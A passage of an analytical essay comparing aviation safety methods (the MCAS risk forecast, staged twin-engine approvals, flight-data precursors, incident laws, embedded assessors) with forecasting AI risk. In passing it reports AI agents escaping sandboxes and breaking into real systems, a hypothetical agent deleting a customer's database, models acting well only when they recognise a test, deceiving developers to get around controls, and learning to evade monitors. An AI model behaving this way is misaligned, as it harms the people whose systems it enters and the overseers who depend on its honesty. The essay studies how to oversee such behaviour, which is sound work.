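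AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 crews in 100 to react within 10 seconds. There was already evidence against that assumption in December. The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew recovered, so one of the first two crews to face the fault had lost control. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. The directive should have improved later crews' chances, but 99% was far better than the results so far.

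The whole forecast depends on that number, as the table shows.

| Share of crews who lose control | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 154 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 770 | 1.4 |

The FAA could defend an eight-month wait if it assumed 1%, but not if it assumed 10%. The board would have seen this if the analysts had given a range instead of a single value. But the National Academies found that the FAA's guidance does not explain how uncertainty in these estimates should affect decisions. The completion date was also a guess. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines' pilots that the fix might take about six weeks. The aircraft did not return to service for two years, and the same calculation over that period would have given at least three times the risk of an eight-month wait.

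The forecast may also not have reached the right people. The FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety told House staff that he was not familiar with its details, and the House committee never learned which senior officials knew of it. In 2022 the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method, according to the National Academies. The National Academies committee made 13 recommendations for improving the method, but the FAA declined to discuss the MAX assessment with the committee, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

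The method did help after the second crash. The FAA finished another assessment on March 12, 2019, two days after the accident, and used it to support grounding the aircraft the next day.

An AI developer could do the same calculation after a first serious incident. Suppose its coding agent deletes a customer's database, and the developer finds that the agent makes the same mistake in one job in a million. If the agent does 20 million jobs a week and customers stop nine out of ten such mistakes, the developer should expect two more deletions a week until it fixes the fault.

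Developers can measure the first of these numbers better than the FAA could, because they can search old logs for the circumstances that caused the mistake and rerun the job. Anthropic searched its logs on a huge scale after its models broke into real systems. But that search counted past cases. To forecast future ones, developers also need to know what share of mistakes people will catch, the equivalent of the FAA's 1%, and they rarely have evidence for it. The method also doesn't suit faults that attackers can exploit, because attempts may jump as soon as the first incident is in the news.

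### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

Twin-engine flights over oceans are an example of staged entry. From 1953, US rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at single-engine speed, which ruled out many direct ocean routes. In 1985 the FAA began to approve routes up to 120 minutes from an airport. In 1988 it raised the limit to 180 minutes for airlines that had flown for a year under the 120-minute limit.

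The main condition was a low rate of engine shutdowns in flight, about 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and 0.02 for the 180-minute limit. Engines shut down often enough for airlines to measure the rate. The FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine hours of experience, and at a rate of 0.05 there would be 12 or 13 shutdowns in that time.

The FAA feared the loss of both engines over the ocean, which is too rare to measure directly. But engineers can calculate its probability from the shutdown rate of a single engine. On a ten-hour flight with engines at the stricter limit of 0.00002 shutdowns per hour, the chance that one of the two fails is 2 × 10 × 0.00002, or 0.0004. The chance that the other fails during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. Multiplying these gives one double failure in about 42 million flights.

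The National Academies point out that the true risk is usually higher when failures depend on each other. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic because a leak had drained its fuel, and the pilots glided to the Azores. The rules therefore also deal with shared causes. For example, airlines avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during the same visit.

AI developers don't yet have an equivalent of the engine shutdown, an event common enough to count and linked to the feared disaster by a calculation people trust. Engineers can use the rate of single-engine shutdowns to calculate the chance of losing both engines. A model's attempts to escape a sandbox may be common enough to count, but nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from them.

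The length of the stages has varied widely. The FAA let the Boeing 777 fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service in 1995, relying on its design and a long test programme instead of a service record. Approval took longer for systems that show pilots the runway through fog. According to the National Academies, the FAA first certified one in 2001, began considering individual airlines' requests to land with them in 2010, and dropped the need for special approval only in a December 2016 rule.

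### The theory of building confidence from safe operation

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021) works out how much a safe early stage proves about future safety. It considers self-driving cars, which nobody can test enough before release to show that they are as safe as a good driver. It finds that gradual expansion can be sound if the early period is short enough and people have some confidence in the system at the start.

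In a simplified version of the argument, an assessor is 90% sure that a system is free of some serious fault. If the fault exists, it causes failures at a constant but unknown rate. The system then gets through 10,000 uses without failing. A high failure rate would probably have caused a failure by now, and a very low one is unlikely to cause one soon. The worst case is somewhere in between, and the assessor can find it by trying every possible rate.

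| Next stage | Highest chance of a failure during it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 more uses | 0.4% |
| 10,000 more uses | 2.6% |
| 100,000 more uses | 7.3% |

Before any use, the highest chance of failure was 10%. The early stage therefore gives strong support for a small expansion but almost none for a large one. With no initial confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance of failure in the next 10,000 uses, so most of the improvement comes from the 90% initial confidence. An operator who doubles total use at each stage faces a worst-case chance of failure of 2.6% at each stage.

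For AI, the initial 90% is hard to justify, because it has to come from knowledge of how the developer built and tested the model. The theory also assumes that the next stage will differ from the last only in scale. The count of safe uses returns to zero with each new model generation, unless someone can show that the new model is as safe as the old one.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the second problem. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organizations to secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards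 that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The restricted stage gave defenders a head start, which was probably its main purpose, but it was much less useful for predicting misuse. Organizations that want to repair their software behave nothing like criminals, so even a million safe uses by those organizations would be weak evidence of what criminals would do. By contrast, twin-engine aircraft flew over the same kind of ocean under the 120-minute limit as under the 180-minute limit, with the same passengers and much the same crews.

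A developer could make a restricted stage more informative by including testers who behave like the people who will use the model later. It could also state beforehand the conditions for moving to the next stage, as the FAA did with engine shutdowns, and widen access by a factor of two or three at a time. None of this is possible with downloadable models, because the developer can't restrict them again if the next stage goes badly.

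### Precursors in flight data

Airlines can learn how safely their crews fly without waiting for accidents. Flight recorders store an aircraft's speed, height and position, and analysts set limits for each. When software finds a flight outside the limits, an experienced pilot looks into the circumstances. The airline in Weener's example had 265 approaches outside the limits in 2,100 flights, or about one in every eight flights.

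The 2,100 flights produced 265 precursors, enough for an airline to tell within another 2,100 flights whether new training had cut the problem by a quarter. At the hull-loss rate of the time, the original flights had about a 0.3% chance of including a hull loss, so an airline that waited for accidents would have learned almost nothing from them.

The precursors are relevant because several landing accidents had begun with an approach that was too high, too fast or too close in. Forecasting accidents from them also requires knowing what share end in an accident. Approach and landing accounted for about half of accidents at the time, or roughly 0.75 hull losses per million flights. If the airline was typical, and if all these accidents began with a bad approach, about one bad approach in 170,000 destroyed an aircraft. An airline that halved its bad approaches could then expect to halve its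 landing accidents only if the share ending in an accident stayed the same. If training removed the mild cases and left the dangerous ones, the accident rate would hardly change.

Weener also warned that the system needs safeguards against punitive use. A pilot who expects punishment will try to stay off the list, and the easiest way to do that may not be the safest way to fly. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a model to avoid whatever their monitors detect. The count of precursors falls, but the model may have learned either to stop behaving dangerously or to do so in ways the monitor misses.

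AI developers already have more records than any airline, because every request to a hosted model passes through their servers. Software can search these records for problems such as attempts to get around a restriction or users who seem to be planning an attack. But Ansari points out that monitoring every request intrudes on users' privacy, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Models that people run on their own computers are mostly unmonitored.

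The weak point is the connection between precursors and accidents. When Anthropic scanned transcripts for more cases like its four break-ins, about 2% showed signs of internet access, but none revealed another case as serious. Developers can use a sign that common to decide where to look, but they can't use it to forecast accidents when nearly every case is harmless. They might find better precursors, such as actions that a safeguard blocked at the last moment, but they would have to measure again for each model generation how often such actions would have caused harm.

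For now, precursor counts are most useful as an alarm. If blocked actions triple in the week after an update, the developer has good reason to investigate, whatever their connection to real accidents.

### AI incident-reporting laws

Monitoring helps outsiders only if companies share what they find. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy while trusting companies to design their own precautions. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

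The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Many of them have signed a code of practice that sets reporting deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

There are few results to judge so far. California's first public summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders don't know how many reports the state has received. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Ziosi thinks California still has to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

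The laws are also better suited to collecting reports of accidents than of precursors. Most of SB 53's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In Europe, according to The Next Web in October 2026, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts companies' tests beyond the AI Act's reach. But many of the clearest warnings about AI agents have come from tests. A law that left out tests would be like an aviation reporting system that ignored flight tests and simulators, and so missed the 10-second delay of Boeing's pilot.

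A count of reports can also mislead because much less is known about decisions that turn out well, a problem Weener noted for aborted takeoffs. When something goes wrong near the speed at which an aircraft can no longer stop on the runway, the pilot has a moment to decide whether to continue the takeoff. In 67 accidents that followed aborted takeoffs, about two-thirds of the decisions were wrong. But Weener's figures, one such decision per 300,000 departures and 243 million flights, suggest about 800 decisions in all, so the 45 or so known mistakes would be about 6% of the total.

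AI incident reports, like aviation's, can't be used to calculate a failure rate unless developers also report how often their models handled similar situations safely. Regulators can still use the reports to learn what kinds of failure occur and to warn other developers.

### Hazards of changes still to come

Prospective hazard listing starts from upcoming changes. Europe's Future Aviation Safety Team (FAST), which aviation authorities and companies set up around 2000, called them "areas of change". Its catalogue had well over 100 entries, including outside developments that could affect aviation. For each area they study, specialists describe how the change will probably unfold and list the hazards it could bring. They also look for hazards that arise when changes combine. Better automation and shorter pilot training, for example, might each be acceptable, but together they could produce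 crews who seldom fly by hand and can't do it well in an emergency. Finally, the specialists suggest precautions and signs that would show a hazard is developing.

FAST's record is hard to judge. One of its early subjects was crews' growing reliance on automation. In 2009 an Air France A330 crashed into the Atlantic after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control, which fits the warning well. But the FAA's team had described similar problems in 1996, so FAST was partly recording a known concern. FAST's list also has so many broad entries that nearly any accident will match one. A fair check would also have to count the accidents FAST did not anticipate and the entries that were not followed by a related accident.

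The National Academies doubt that any method can find every hazard in advance. They note that even fairly small changes to sound aircraft have produced surprises, and that some gaps in knowledge appear only with experience of the new system. One response is to build data collection into a new technology from the start, so that analysts can catch surprises while they are still minor. Even an incomplete list of hazards helps, because engineers can use it to decide what to record.

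The method may suit AI despite its slow pace. A year-long study of one model would be out of date, but many changes last through several model generations. For example, agents have been working unattended for longer and longer, and specialists could study that trend without knowing which model comes next. Ziosi names a harder case for California, AI that fully automates AI research, which might set off very rapid progress.

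AI researchers have been fairly good at anticipating kinds of hazard. Ziosi points out that several once-hypothetical risks are now documented, including models that exploit unknown flaws in software and gain unauthorized access to outside databases. Researchers had also long worried that a model might behave well only when it recognized a test. But most of these warnings didn't include a date or a rate. Someone who took them seriously would have built stronger sandboxes but couldn't have forecast the number of break-ins in 2026.

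### Outside assessors at AI developers

Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing mentioned in at least six internal documents the simulator test in which its pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, according to the House Transportation Committee. An outside inspector with access to those documents might have found the test before the first crash, and after the crash would have had a strong argument against the FAA's 1% figure.

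AI developers began to give outsiders this kind of access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

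OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This kind of access could correct several problems that make AI forecasts unreliable. Assessors could see results for models a company decided not to release, find out which safeguards were active in a test, and ask engineers what worries them. They could also check whether a model's good results came from better training or from recognizing the test. None of this gives a probability by itself, but it could improve the numbers used to estimate one.

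The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only persuade and publish. Six people also can't follow everything in a company where AI agents do much of the work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem, which is that evaluators may have conflicts of interest when they take money from the developers they assess. It also notes that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independence, covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

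Even an independent inspector can miss a safety problem by checking only for compliance with the rules. In early 2019, before the second crash, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing reviewed how Boeing had developed the MAX's software. In its draft, the office found no violation of the rules. The House Transportation Committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since a design could comply with them and still be unsafe. An assessor who checks only whether an AI developer has followed its own safety policy could make the same mistake.

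Both arrangements are less than two months old, so it is too early to say whether they help. One early sign will be how quickly the assessors can publish. If OpenAI asks for a two-month delay, a warning about one model may appear after the next model has replaced it.
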